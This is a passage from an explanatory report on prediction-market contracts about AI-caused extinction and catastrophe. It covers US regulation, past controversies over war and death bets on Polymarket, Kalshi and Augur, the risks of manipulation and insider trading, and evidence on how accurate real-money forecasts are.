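Registered exchanges have a separate duty to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. This duty covers every contract, even those unrelated to crime or war, so an extinction contract could pass the first step of the new rule and still break the law. The CFTC drew attention to the duty in an advisory before the June proposal, according to the law firm Katten.

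Traders can manipulate a contract by causing the event, by interfering with the decision on whether it happened, or by moving the price in order to sell at a profit. The first method makes no sense for extinction. The second is barely possible, because Kalshi's staff, or anyone else alive to receive a false report of extinction, would know it was false. An exchange with badly written terms might still settle the contract by mistake.

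The third method is a real danger, because the main reason to buy Yes is to resell it. Someone could buy many contracts, publish an alarming but false claim about an AI system and sell before others learned it was false. This is easier when a contract is thinly traded, because a small purchase can move the price. Prices can also jump on little news, as when the Jesus contract nearly doubled in price after Polymarket opened a side bet on it. The CFTC could reasonably ask an exchange how it would detect such a scheme, and a ban on side bets would be only part of the answer.

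The cyberattack contract's price would have a firmer basis, but a trader could profit by causing the event. Suppose an exchange capped each member's possible loss at $25,000, as Kalshi did for one contract in 2022. An attacker could buy 1.25 million Yes contracts at 2 cents each and collect $1.25 million after the attack. That is a large sum, but someone able to kill a thousand people through computer systems could probably get more by demanding a ransom.

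The attacker would also need other traders to put up $1.225 million for the No side. Kalshi's contract on a pause in AI research had drawn only about $27,000 in total trading by February 2026, so an attacker would be unlikely to find that much money on a contract with similar trading volume. A registered exchange also must know who its customers are, which would help the police. A lower limit would reduce the incentive further, but it would make the contract less valuable to a hospital that wanted protection. At a limit of $1,000, neither the attacker nor the hospital could collect more than $50,000.

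All three contracts would raise concerns about insider trading. An employee at an AI company might discover that a model could hack into power stations, and buy Yes before the company told anyone. That trade would make the price a more accurate forecast, but the CFTC counts the risk of such trades against a contract.

An exchange could reduce this risk by barring employees of AI companies from trading the contract, but it would then lose some of the traders who know most about the subject.

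### Exchanges outside the rules

The special rule and the DEATH BETS Act apply only to CFTC-registered exchanges and clearing houses, so the 90-day review would not apply to a contract on Polymarket's offshore exchange or on a permissionless one such as Augur.

These exchanges are still subject to US law. The duty to register, which led to Polymarket's 2022 penalty, applies whatever the contracts are about. An offshore exchange can comply by keeping Americans out, but a program on a blockchain may have no operator to exclude them. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the CFTC may make further rules on how the Act applies to prediction markets on blockchains.

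Other countries' gambling and financial laws may also apply, depending on where an exchange operates and where its customers live. A search found no foreign rule that specifically covers bets on extinction.

Polymarket's offshore exchange has listed war contracts that a registered exchange could probably not defend, including one on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. If US restrictions on contract subjects were the main obstacle to an extinction contract, this exchange would be a natural place to find one, but none turned up there either. The company may have become more careful since it gained a licensed American business in 2025, because regulators could hold its offshore listings against it. But it operated abroad for more than three years before that, and no extinction contract turned up from those years.

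## What happened when exchanges offered contracts on war, death and disaster?

Exchanges kept most of these contracts open despite public anger. But anger ended a Pentagon forecasting project in 2003 before it opened to the public. In 2026, Polymarket removed two contracts, one on a nuclear detonation and one on the rescue of American pilots, after critics attacked them. An exchange could reasonably fear a similar reaction to an extinction contract. That fear doesn't explain why no exchange listed one earlier, because Polymarket had offered nuclear contracts since at least 2023.

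### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

In 2001 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding work on prediction markets. The firm Net Exchange used some of the money to develop the Policy Analysis Market, with help from Robin Hanson and other academics. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also bet on combinations of events to forecast, for example, how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

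Hanson recalls in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that the team had only $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. A hundred testers were to start with $100 each in September 2003, and the public was to join in January.

A sample screen on the project's website showed examples in the background that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference about the project. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003). Dorgan asked people to imagine another country taking bets on the assassination of an American politician, ABC News reported in *Pentagon Web Site Promotes Betting on Terror*. Newspapers joined the criticism the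 next day, and the Pentagon cancelled the project that same day, according to Meirowitz and Tucker's *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (2004).

Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. He adds that nobody in Congress asked whether the claim was true or whether the team could drop the most offensive parts. In Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), he blamed the cancellation on the website's examples.

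Hanson later compared press reports on the project and found that better-informed coverage was more favourable, according to Econlib (2005). The finding deserves some caution because he was assessing criticism of his own work. Even if it is right, it would offer an exchange little reassurance, because the first daily reports were the most hostile and the Pentagon gave in within a day.

The Pentagon was also easier to pressure than a private exchange because it depended on Congress for money. The Senate had already voted to stop funding the office that ran the programme, because of privacy concerns about a different project. The case shows how quickly anger can build, but it is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do.

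### Death contracts on Augur

Augur, the permissionless exchange, opened in July 2018. MIT Technology Review's *The latest blockchain use case* (2018) reported that users soon created contracts on the deaths of Donald Trump, Jeff Bezos, Warren Buffett and the actress Betty White. These contracts drew much more news coverage than trading. CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* reported that people had staked nearly $1.5 million on the whole platform, but Vice found that most of the death contracts had few or no bets. One on Trump's death that year had dozens of trades. Reason traced the alarm to one person who bet on whether Trump would survive 2018, apparently as a joke.

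Predictions.Global, a website that displayed Augur's contracts, hid the ones on assassination. Augur's developers instead announced on 24 July that they had given up their emergency control over the program. Gerard (2018), in *Augur's big problem is not the assassination markets*, notes that they gave it up only after the first death contracts had appeared, and says they wanted to be able to deny responsibility.

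Bad publicity therefore couldn't force a contract on Augur to close. If fear of public anger were the only obstacle to an extinction contract, someone with no reputation to protect could have opened one there. The death contracts suggest that few people would have traded it.

### Half a billion dollars on strikes against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Since December, people had traded more than $529 million of Polymarket contracts on whether and when the US would strike, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*.

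Senators and commentators accused people of profiting from advance knowledge of the attack, but Polymarket kept offering contracts on the war. Representative Seth Moulton, a Democrat and former Marine, counted more than 200 of them in early April.

Polymarket defended these contracts by saying that they inform people in danger. In a notice on its Middle East pages, reproduced in The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul*, the company said that people affected by the attacks had dozens of questions that television news and X could not answer. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, said in March that people in the region had told him they used its prices to decide whether to sleep near a bomb shelter. He called this "an undeniable value proposition that did not exist before" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots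 in Iran*).

Polymarket had also pointed out that it took no fees on its controversial contracts. This was a weak defence in 2025 because, as White notes in *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise*, it charged no fees on its other contracts either.

Supporters of the Pentagon project had argued differently in 2003, saying that intelligence agencies often pay unsavoury people for information and that a market could gather some of the same knowledge without paying them.

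The New Republic doubts that Polymarket consulted people under attack, and compares its users' guesses to a horoscope. But if the prices were accurate, a family in Tel Aviv or Tehran could use them to decide where to sleep. This defence of war contracts would also apply to a contract on an AI system shutting down a power grid, since a hospital could check its generators when the price rose. It wouldn't apply to an extinction contract, because the price doesn't follow the risk.

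### Kalshi's contract on Ali Khamenei

Kalshi opened a contract called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" on 8 January 2026, with deadlines in March, April and September. According to the summary on the page, the contract would settle as Yes if Iran's leader left office before the deadline. But under the formal terms, if he left solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last price before his death.

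Risch and Gliksman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California on 5 March, puts trading at about $54 million across all the deadlines. DeFi Rate's figure is $21.7 million, which may cover only one deadline.

The American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February. Kalshi paused trading at 2:59 p.m. New York time, hours after reports of his death began circulating, according to the complaint. It closed the contract that night and applied the exception for death.

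Golan's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in New York on 24 March, describes how this affected one trader. Golan had bought 1,436 Yes contracts with the April deadline for $574.75 before fees, expecting to receive $1,436. Kalshi settled them at 29 cents each and paid him $416.44, about $182 less than he had spent, including fees.

Press accounts of what Kalshi did next don't agree. The Nation says Kalshi cancelled every bet and issued refunds, while The New Republic says it refunded fees but not losses. Kalshi's own account is different from both. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote on 1 March that it had reimbursed all fees and net losses and that "No trader lost money on this market." The messages quoted in Golan's complaint describe three steps:

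- Kalshi would refund the fees on every trade.
- It would pay for contracts bought before the death at the last price before the death.
- It would make up the difference for anyone who had paid more than that price after the death.

Some traders posted records of losses that they said Kalshi had not covered. A Kalshi employee replied that the refunds appeared as separate credits in the traders' accounts. The payments cost Kalshi roughly $2.2 million, according to an unnamed source quoted by the Washington Post. OutKick's *Kalshi Owes Bettors $54 Million On Ayatollah Khamenei's Death* repeats that figure.

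The plaintiffs want the full dollar for each Yes contract, so a refund wouldn't settle the lawsuits. They claim Kalshi hid the exception in fine print while advertising the contract on social media. A search found no ruling in either case.

Kalshi also angered people who thought the contract should not have existed. Amanda Fischer, a former chief of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, called such bets a proxy for war or assassination, according to Protos' *Kalshi uses 'death carve-out' to avoid paying out on Ali Khamenei ousting*. Kalshi meant the exception for death to prevent this kind of criticism, but still faced it, along with complaints from a second group about the exception itself.

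Mansour acknowledged that some people would prefer contracts without the exception. He wrote that they wanted simpler rules and pointed out that oil futures can also serve as bets on war and death, DL News reported. He kept the exception, and the next day Kalshi filed the rule on deaths described earlier.

Kalshi told users that it had limited the payouts to avoid breaking US laws against profiting from death and assassination, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). But Gemini, another registered exchange, settled its contract on whether Khamenei would remain in office as an ordinary No after he died, according to DeFi Rate. White also found in 2025 that Kalshi's contract on Trump's departure had an exception for death, but its contract on Jerome Powell's departure from the Federal Reserve did not. So Kalshi's policy seems to have been partly a choice, and Kalshi didn't always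 apply it.

The exception also made the price a poor forecast. Let *a* be the chance that Khamenei leaves office alive before the deadline, and *d* the chance that he dies in office first. A Yes pays $1 in the first case and roughly its own current price, *P*, in the second. Its fair price is therefore:

*P* = *a* + *dP*, which gives *P* = *a* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If Khamenei has a 5% chance of leaving office alive and a 30% chance of dying in office, Yes should cost about 7 cents, although the chance that he will be out of office is 35%. Khamenei was already dead when Gliksman bought 781 Yes contracts at 6.4 cents, eight minutes before Kalshi paused trading. Anyone who read that price as the chance of a change of leader would have been badly misled. Kalshi could avoid criticism by adding a similar exception to a contract on an AI catastrophe, but the price would then not reflect the risk of the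 deaths that people most wanted to forecast.

### The contracts that Polymarket removed

On 3 March 2026, three days after Khamenei's death, Polymarket posted on X that traders saw a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. The contract behind the post had deadlines at the end of March, June and December. It had drawn at least $650,000 in trading, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026).

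Critics called the contract ghoulish and warned that military insiders could profit from it. Polymarket deleted the post and took down the contract. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* described removing the contract as unusual, because the site still showed many older contracts that had already paid out.

A month later, Iranian forces shot down two American military planes, and Polymarket offered a contract on when rescuers would find the crew. One airman was still missing. Moulton called the betting disgusting and said the missing airman could be somebody's neighbour or friend. Polymarket removed the contract, apologised and said it was investigating how the listing had passed its internal checks.

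These removals are the best evidence that reputation affects what Polymarket lists. US restrictions on contract subjects don't apply to its offshore exchange, and if they did, they would cover strikes on Iran as clearly as a nuclear attack. The table compares the contracts Polymarket removed with ones it kept. The figures for the older nuclear contracts come from TodayOnChain's *Polymarket shelves nuclear detonation markets after outcry*.

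| Polymarket contract | Trading | What happened to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation in 2023 | nearly $700,000 | Settled as No | TodayOnChain |
| Nuclear detonation by a 2025 deadline | over $1.7 million | Settled as No | TodayOnChain |
| US strikes on Iran | over $529 million | Paid out after the strikes | The Nation |
| Nuclear detonation in 2026 | at least $650,000 | Removed in March 2026 | The Block |
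| Rescue of American pilots | – | Removed in April 2026 | Rogelberg |

Polymarket had allowed nuclear contracts for years, so the subject alone can't explain why it removed this one. But in March 2026 a war had just begun, and the company had drawn attention to the contract. The Block later attributed the removal to criticism on social media.

But anger alone can't be the explanation either, since the strike contracts also caused an outcry and Polymarket kept them. They had attracted about 800 times as much trading as the nuclear contract, so Polymarket would have lost far more customers by removing them. It seems to weigh public anger against a contract's value to its business, and to give up those with little trading.

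Other explanations are possible. Polymarket may have feared that regulators would punish its new American exchange for contracts listed offshore. Its staff may also have come to think the nuclear contract was wrong. Polymarket cited "integrity standards" in its statement on the pilots but did not say what they were, and two removals are too few to infer a clear rule from.

### Would people be as angry about an extinction contract?

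The nuclear contract is the closest precedent for a contract on AI-caused extinction, because both concern a catastrophe that could kill a very large number of people and both would appeal to few traders. If Polymarket would give up a contract with $650,000 in trading after a day or so of criticism, it has little reason to start one that might draw a few thousand dollars.

There are also reasons to expect a milder response to an extinction contract. The contract on the pilots was offensive because an identifiable man was missing and his family might see the odds, whereas an extinction contract has no particular victim. Many Christians understand the return of Jesus to involve the end of the world too, and people have mostly treated Polymarket's contract on it as a curiosity.

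The public reaction to a contract on AI-caused extinction would probably depend on the news. On a quiet day, people might laugh at a 3% chance of extinction or share it as a warning. A week after an AI system had killed people, the same contract could look as callous as a bet on nuclear war did during the attack on Iran. An exchange can't control when such a disaster happens, and a contract that runs to 2030 would expose it to that risk for several years.

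This makes reputation a believable reason for Polymarket not to list an extinction contract now. It doesn't explain well why the company listed none in the years before March 2026, when it offered contracts on nuclear weapons, the spread of the California wildfires and whether a YouTuber would survive a 40-day fast in the desert. The explanation fits Kalshi better, because Kalshi has been more cautious about death throughout.

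### Does a contract reward whoever causes the event?

Someone could use a contract on a death to pay a killer. Suppose a person who wants a politician dead bets $95,000 that the politician will survive, buying 100,000 No contracts at 95 cents each. A killer takes the other side for $5,000, commits the murder and collects $100,000. The first person has paid for a killing without knowing who the killer was. Critics of Augur called its death contracts assassination markets because they feared this arrangement.

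The objection that traders could profit by causing the disaster fails for extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect. Someone could still buy Yes shares, leak a dangerous AI system and sell when the scare raised the price, but a thinly traded contract wouldn't have enough buyers to make that worthwhile.

Unlike someone who bet on extinction and caused it, an attacker who bet on a survivable catastrophe could collect, like the hypothetical cyberattacker in the previous section. But the Pentagon project limited each bet to a few tens of dollars, so such a person would have had almost nothing to gain.

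Defenders of these contracts can reply that people can already profit from harm they cause. Someone planning to shut down a power grid could bet against the electricity company's shares, which are much easier to trade in large amounts. This is a good reply for an attack on a large company, but it is weaker for an event that no share price follows closely, such as the death of one person.

Critics worry more about people who already have the power to cause an event than about hired killers. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said officials who decided on war with Iran had probably bet on it, though that remains an accusation. A small financial incentive might be enough to sway an official who is undecided about an attack, or a manager who is deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release. A manager who holds Yes contracts on an AI disaster could profit from a reckless decision.

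Traders can also profit by changing the record of an event. The Nation describes a case involving a Polymarket contract on the date of Iran's first successful missile strike on Israel. Intercepted missiles didn't count. After Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at The Times of Israel, covered an Iranian missile attack on 10 March, people who had bet against that date demanded that he change his report to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed. Others circulated a fake screenshot in which he seemed to withdraw the story. One man with $900,000 at stake threatened to kill him and claimed to know where his family was.

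Those traders had no influence over the missile, so they put pressure on the reporter. A contract on an AI-caused catastrophe would invite similar pressure, because the result might depend on what a few investigators said about the cause. A trader who held No might threaten the investigators, or offer them a share of the winnings, to get them to blame a human operator. An exchange could reduce this risk by relying on several independent sources, but a contested result would then take longer to settle.

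### Do insiders profit?

In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces. They allege that he knew in advance about the January operation in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, bet about $33,000 on related Polymarket contracts and made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin on 7 December, according to This Week in Gambling.

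In a similar case, Israeli authorities indicted two people in February for using classified military information to bet on Polymarket during the June 2025 war with Iran, Protos reported.

The trades before the February attack on Iran also looked suspicious. According to The Nation, the New York Times found more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 in the 24 hours before the strikes, and at least 16 accounts that each made more than $100,000. Analysts at Bubblemaps, which tracks blockchain transactions, found six accounts that had opened within a day of the strikes and won a total of $1.2 million. Good timing doesn't prove inside knowledge, because an American fleet was already near Iran, many people expected an attack, and with enough traders guessing different dates, some were bound to be right.

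These trades bother people for several reasons. The winners take money from people who couldn't have had the same information. Their bets may reveal a secret operation to the enemy, which is one reason senators gave for the DEATH BETS Act. And soldiers or officials who profit from a secret may start to care more about the bet than about the mission.

The main reply is that informed trading makes prices accurate. Suppose a contract on an AI system shutting down a power grid trades at 2 cents. An engineer at an AI company discovers that a new model can break into the grid's computers, and she puts the chance of a shutdown at 40%. Her buying raises the price to 20 cents. Hospitals and electricity companies see the jump and check their defences, although she has told nobody what she knows. If the exchange had kept her out, the price would have stayed at 2 cents.

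Even The New Republic, which is hostile to these exchanges, agrees that when their prices move ahead of the news, it is because some traders know more than others. Coplan's defence of war contracts depends on this too, because a family can use a price to decide when to sleep near a shelter only if somebody who knows about the attack has moved the price by trading. Yet Polymarket's guidelines prohibit trading on nonpublic information, and Kalshi says it takes steps to police insider trading. The exchanges promote their prices as an early warning while banning some of the trades most likely to provide it.

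The reply is stronger for AI dangers than for military raids, because early warning of a dangerous AI system might save lives, while early warning of a raid may get soldiers killed. But the engineer could warn people directly, and the contract gives her a reason to wait until she has bought all she wants at a low price. A reward for reporting dangers would encourage her to speak sooner.

Insiders can also drive away the people they trade with. Suppose ordinary traders know that the chance of a shutdown is 2%, but also suspect that one Yes buyer in ten is an insider, and that insiders buy only when the chance is 40%. When Ben sells a Yes, the average chance that he will have to pay is:

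0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

Ben should therefore ask for at least 5.8 cents. At that price, people who think the chance is 2% stop buying, so insiders make up a larger share of the remaining buyers, and Ben has to raise his price again. Eventually he may stop offering Yes at all. A market with many eager amateurs can keep trading despite this, as Polymarket's strike contracts did, but a contract on an AI disaster with a few thousand dollars in trading might not.

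An insider's warning may also come too late to be useful. The rush of large bets that the Times found came in the 24 hours before the strikes on Iran. If those traders did know about the attack, a family watching the price would have had at most a day to find a shelter, and would first have had to tell the insiders from the traders who were guessing.

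## Do real-money prices forecast better than play money and expert panels?

Real-money prices forecast slightly better than play money and expert panels on some questions but not on others. In the best-known comparison, on American football, play money did just as well. On inflation and the 2024 US election, real-money prices mostly matched or beat surveys of economists and poll-based models, though the samples were small. None of these studies tested forecasts of a distant event that has never happened.

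The advantage of real-money prices over free forecasts limits how much people lose when exchanges list no extinction contract. If a free forecast is just as good, they lose very little.

### Football with and without money

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites on 208 professional football games in autumn 2003. People bet their own money on TradeSports and free points on NewsFutures, where the players with the most points could use them to bid for a few real prizes each month. The researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on the day of the game.

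The average error, measured as the probability that a site gave to the losing team, was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures, a difference well within the range of chance. In a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, NewsFutures prices ranked 11th and TradeSports prices 12th after 14 weeks.

The two sites don't seem to have simply copied the bookmakers' odds. Their prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, and a statistical model that used both to predict the winner gave them equal weight.

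The researchers suggested that real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but also gives more influence to those who are rich for reasons other than good forecasting, such as an inheritance. On NewsFutures, players could get rich only by being right, and some had built up 20,000 times the points they started with.

Football suits play money unusually well. Newspapers and television cover every team closely, so traders don't need a cash reward to find information, and few have any reason to hide what they think. The researchers acknowledged both points. The lead author was chief executive of NewsFutures, which gave him a commercial interest in the result.

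Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money ones on events outside sport. People may need a reward to research subjects that get less coverage, which would explain the difference. The difference also makes the football result a poor guide to contracts on AI.

### Kalshi against professional economists

Kalshi lists contracts on many possible levels of inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, so its prices together imply a probability for each level. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a working paper in a Federal Reserve series, compares forecasts derived from these prices with economists' forecasts.

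Kalshi's median forecast for headline inflation missed the published figure by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for the Bloomberg consensus, which summarises economists' forecasts. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard of evidence. For unemployment, the errors were almost the same, at 0.107 and 0.109. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, Kalshi's median did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

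Some of Kalshi's edge on headline inflation may come from timing. Its traders could react to news until the figure came out, while Bloomberg had collected its forecasts a little earlier.

Kalshi's median forecast of the Fed's interest rate was exactly right just before every meeting in the sample, which began in 2022. Interest-rate futures did slightly worse, mainly because of one meeting in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly favoured a half-point cut over a quarter-point one. Five months before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was about the same as that of professionals surveyed by the New York Fed.

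Traders and professionals disagreed more about extreme outcomes. For 2025, Kalshi's prices implied much higher probabilities of inflation above 4% and of a shrinking economy than the surveys did. Diercks and colleagues suggest that traders may have paid extra for protection against these outcomes, or that amateurs may have seen the risks differently. If a market price on an AI disaster differed from expert forecasts, readers would be equally unsure why.

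### The 2024 election

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) used trading records supplied by Kalshi to compare forecasts of the 2024 US election. They scored the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

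In the presidential race, Kalshi and three other markets without low betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models.

This result is not decisive, because the presidential race was a single event. The markets' scores correspond roughly to a steady 58% chance for Donald Trump, since (1 − 0.58)² is about 0.18, while the models' forecasts were even. If Kamala Harris had won, the same 58% would have scored about 0.34, worse than the models, which would still have scored about 0.25.

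Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than the models in all seven battleground states, and more accurate than two of the models across 19 Senate races. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because polls often err in the same direction across many states in the same election.

Kalshi did worse where there was little trading. Six days before the vote, it opened contracts on 24 House districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these, while the model from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 (lower is better). The average district drew about $10,000, roughly as much as Polymarket's contract on the removal of an Anthropic model. An extinction contract might well attract no more.

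The table compares the main results. The units differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Forecast | Error of real-money prices | Error of the alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 football games | 0.439 | 0.436 (play money) | Servan-Schreiber and colleagues |
| Headline inflation | 0.063 | 0.081 (economists) | Diercks and colleagues |
| Unemployment | 0.107 | 0.109 (economists) | Diercks and colleagues |
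| 2024 presidential race | 0.166 to 0.185 | 0.241 to 0.252 (poll-based models) | Crane and Strumpf |
| 24 House districts | 0.241 | 0.192 (poll-based model) | Crane and Strumpf |

The Intercept's *These Apps Let You Bet on Deportations and Famine* reports a less favourable study of the same election. The study found that over the last five weeks of the campaign, political prices beat chance 78% of the time on Kalshi, 67% on Polymarket and 93% on PredictIt, an older exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract. But PredictIt's score on the presidential race was 0.219, worse than those of the four larger markets in Crane and Strumpf's comparison.

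The two findings can both be true. A count of how often prices beat chance ignores how close the prices were to 0 or 100%, and it favours an exchange that lists easier contracts. But the less favourable study also found that prices for the same event on different exchanges often reacted very differently to the same news, which wouldn't happen if every exchange absorbed news efficiently.

### Long shots and long waits

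Most people would consider extinction by 2030 a long shot, and bettors have historically overpaid for long shots. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought at under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. For a 5-cent contract, a 60% average loss means the event happens about 2% of the time, ignoring fees.

The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed about 588 million trades. Buyers who paid under 10 cents for a contract lost 19.3 cents per dollar, but the margin of error includes zero. The loss fell to 6.3 cents when the researchers weighted all contracts equally, and became a gain of 4.1 cents when they grouped related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, and weighted the groups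 equally. Therefore, no standard discount would turn a 3-cent price into a reliable probability.

Prices also tend to be less accurate when the result is further away. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, using the formula:

logit(actual frequency) = *a* + *b* × logit(price)

Here logit(*x*) means ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)). When *a* is 0, a *b* of 1 means events happen as often as their prices imply, and a *b* above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so long shots cost too much.

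On Kalshi, *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a result and 1.32 more than a month before it. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.32, a 10-cent contract would pay off about 5% of the time. For political contracts more than a month from a result, *b* was 1.73, which would lower that to about 2%. Le excluded prices below 5 cents, where an extinction contract would probably trade, and put all contracts more than a month from a result in one group. The formula therefore can't be used to correct a 3-cent price on an event years away.

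The cost of locking up money probably explains part of why long shots are overpriced. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Page and Clemen, which found that long shots on another exchange, InTrade, were overpriced when the result was far away but not when it was close. But Kalshi's long shots were overpriced even within ten days of the result, when waiting costs almost nothing, so its traders also seem to overestimate small chances.

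Heavier trading may make prices more accurate on long-running contracts. Asterisk found that busier contracts were more accurate if they ran for at least 90 days, but found no significant link for shorter ones. The author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, couldn't compare the exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold because the platforms had too few questions in common. He concluded that the exchanges had not shown they were more accurate than earlier methods.

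Prices can also be too low. In late 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit, Kalshi's traders gave a 3% chance that German COVID-19 cases would exceed 35,000 in the last full week of December. The contract settled as Yes.

### How many results does it take to check a 3% forecast?

The German result doesn't prove that 3% was wrong, because events with a 3% chance should happen about three times in a hundred. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. One result isn't enough to check calibration, and checking it for small probabilities takes hundreds of results.

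Suppose traders price 100 unrelated events at 3 cents each, and a sceptic thinks the true chance of each is 1%. The traders expect three of the events to happen and the sceptic expects one. But even if the traders are right, there is about a one-in-five chance that no more than one will happen.

With 500 events, the traders expect 15 to happen and the sceptic expects five. An observer could decide in advance to side with the traders if at least ten happen. This rule would give the wrong answer about 7% of the time if the traders were right, and about 3% of the time if the sceptic were right.

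Kalshi has settled enough contracts for researchers to check its long shots in this way, but an extinction contract is a single question. Suppose the traders put the chance of extinction at 3% a year and the sceptic puts it at 1%. The chance of surviving a year is then 97% by the traders' estimate and 99% by the sceptic's, so a year of survival favours the sceptic's estimate by only 1.02 to 1. Even 30 yearly contracts that all settled as No would favour it by less than 2 to 1.

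Traders' records on other questions could be a substitute, but only if their skill carries over. People who forecast inflation see a new figure every month and can learn from their mistakes. To forecast AI-caused extinction, they would have to judge arguments about systems nobody has built yet. A trader who can predict which AI model will rank first next month may be no better than anyone else at judging those arguments.

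### What would money add to public estimates of extinction?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years was greater than 10%. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) compares this with other estimates of p(doom), the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put his between 10% and 25%, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has said 70%. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, believes the chance is above zero but has said he never knew how to put an exact number on it.

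Wright objects that nobody has a formula for these numbers and that they are hunches presented as statistics. Some critics also consider the warnings marketing, made while Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues really are scared.

This dispute is a good reason to want a market. People who give a number in an interview don't lose money if it is wrong, and readers can't tell whether they believe it. A contract would also require a precise question. Hubinger had earlier put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%, but that figure had no ten-year limit, and existential risk can include disasters that some people survive.

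Supporters of real-money markets expect betting to make it costly for people to say things they don't believe. The 2024 election offers some evidence for this. Kalshi users who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Crane and Strumpf found no link between the positions of users with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas. On PredictIt in 2016, where the betting limit kept stakes small, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%.

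These differences suggest that serious bettors set their politics aside, but don't prove that money caused this. People choose how often to trade, so the frequent traders may have been less partisan from the start.

Money should also lead well-informed people to bet more and do more research. Their betting produces a public price that changes with the news. In 2025, for example, Kalshi's price for a July interest-rate cut rose to 25 cents after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after a strong employment report. The New York Fed's survey, by contrast, comes out only about every six weeks.

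An extinction contract would provide almost none of this, because its price wouldn't track the risk. Buying Yes would show Hubinger's sincerity only as burning the money would, and the largest stakes on No might come from people with the lowest cost of capital rather than the best information.

A contract on a survivable catastrophe could provide all these benefits, but traders would earn little by correcting a small error. Suppose Clara's research convinces her that a contract priced at 3 cents should cost 1 cent. If she spends $1,000 on No at 97 cents, her expected profit is about $21 (1,000 ÷ 0.97 × 0.02) before fees and lost interest, which wouldn't pay for a day's research.

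Even a busy market's price may differ from its traders' average opinion. Bürgi and colleagues describe a model by Manski (2006) in which traders stake everything they have and care only about their average profit. In that model, a price of *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At 3 cents, the average belief could be anywhere between 0.09% and 5.9%. Under some other assumptions about how much people bet, the price equals the average belief.

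Public estimates are already available without real-money markets. Manifold's market on extinction by 2100 was at 14% in early 2026. We found no current estimate from Metaculus. Manifold's traders can't use their winnings after extinction either, but they give up little by betting points on what they believe, which may be why the price isn't close to zero.

Scoring forecasters instead of letting them trade doesn't solve the problem. A site like Metaculus can score a forecast of extinction only if humanity survives, so a user who cared only about her record would enter the lowest probability allowed. Reciprocal scoring avoids this by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, but forecasters who agree may all be wrong.

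## Can other financial prices stand in for the missing market?

Other financial prices can't replace an extinction contract. Long-term interest rates are the best candidate, because they should rise if enough people expect AI to kill everyone. But they should also rise if people expect AI to make everyone rich, and they move for many reasons unrelated to AI. Insurance prices reflect only disasters that leave survivors to pay, and share prices combine investors' hopes and fears about AI.

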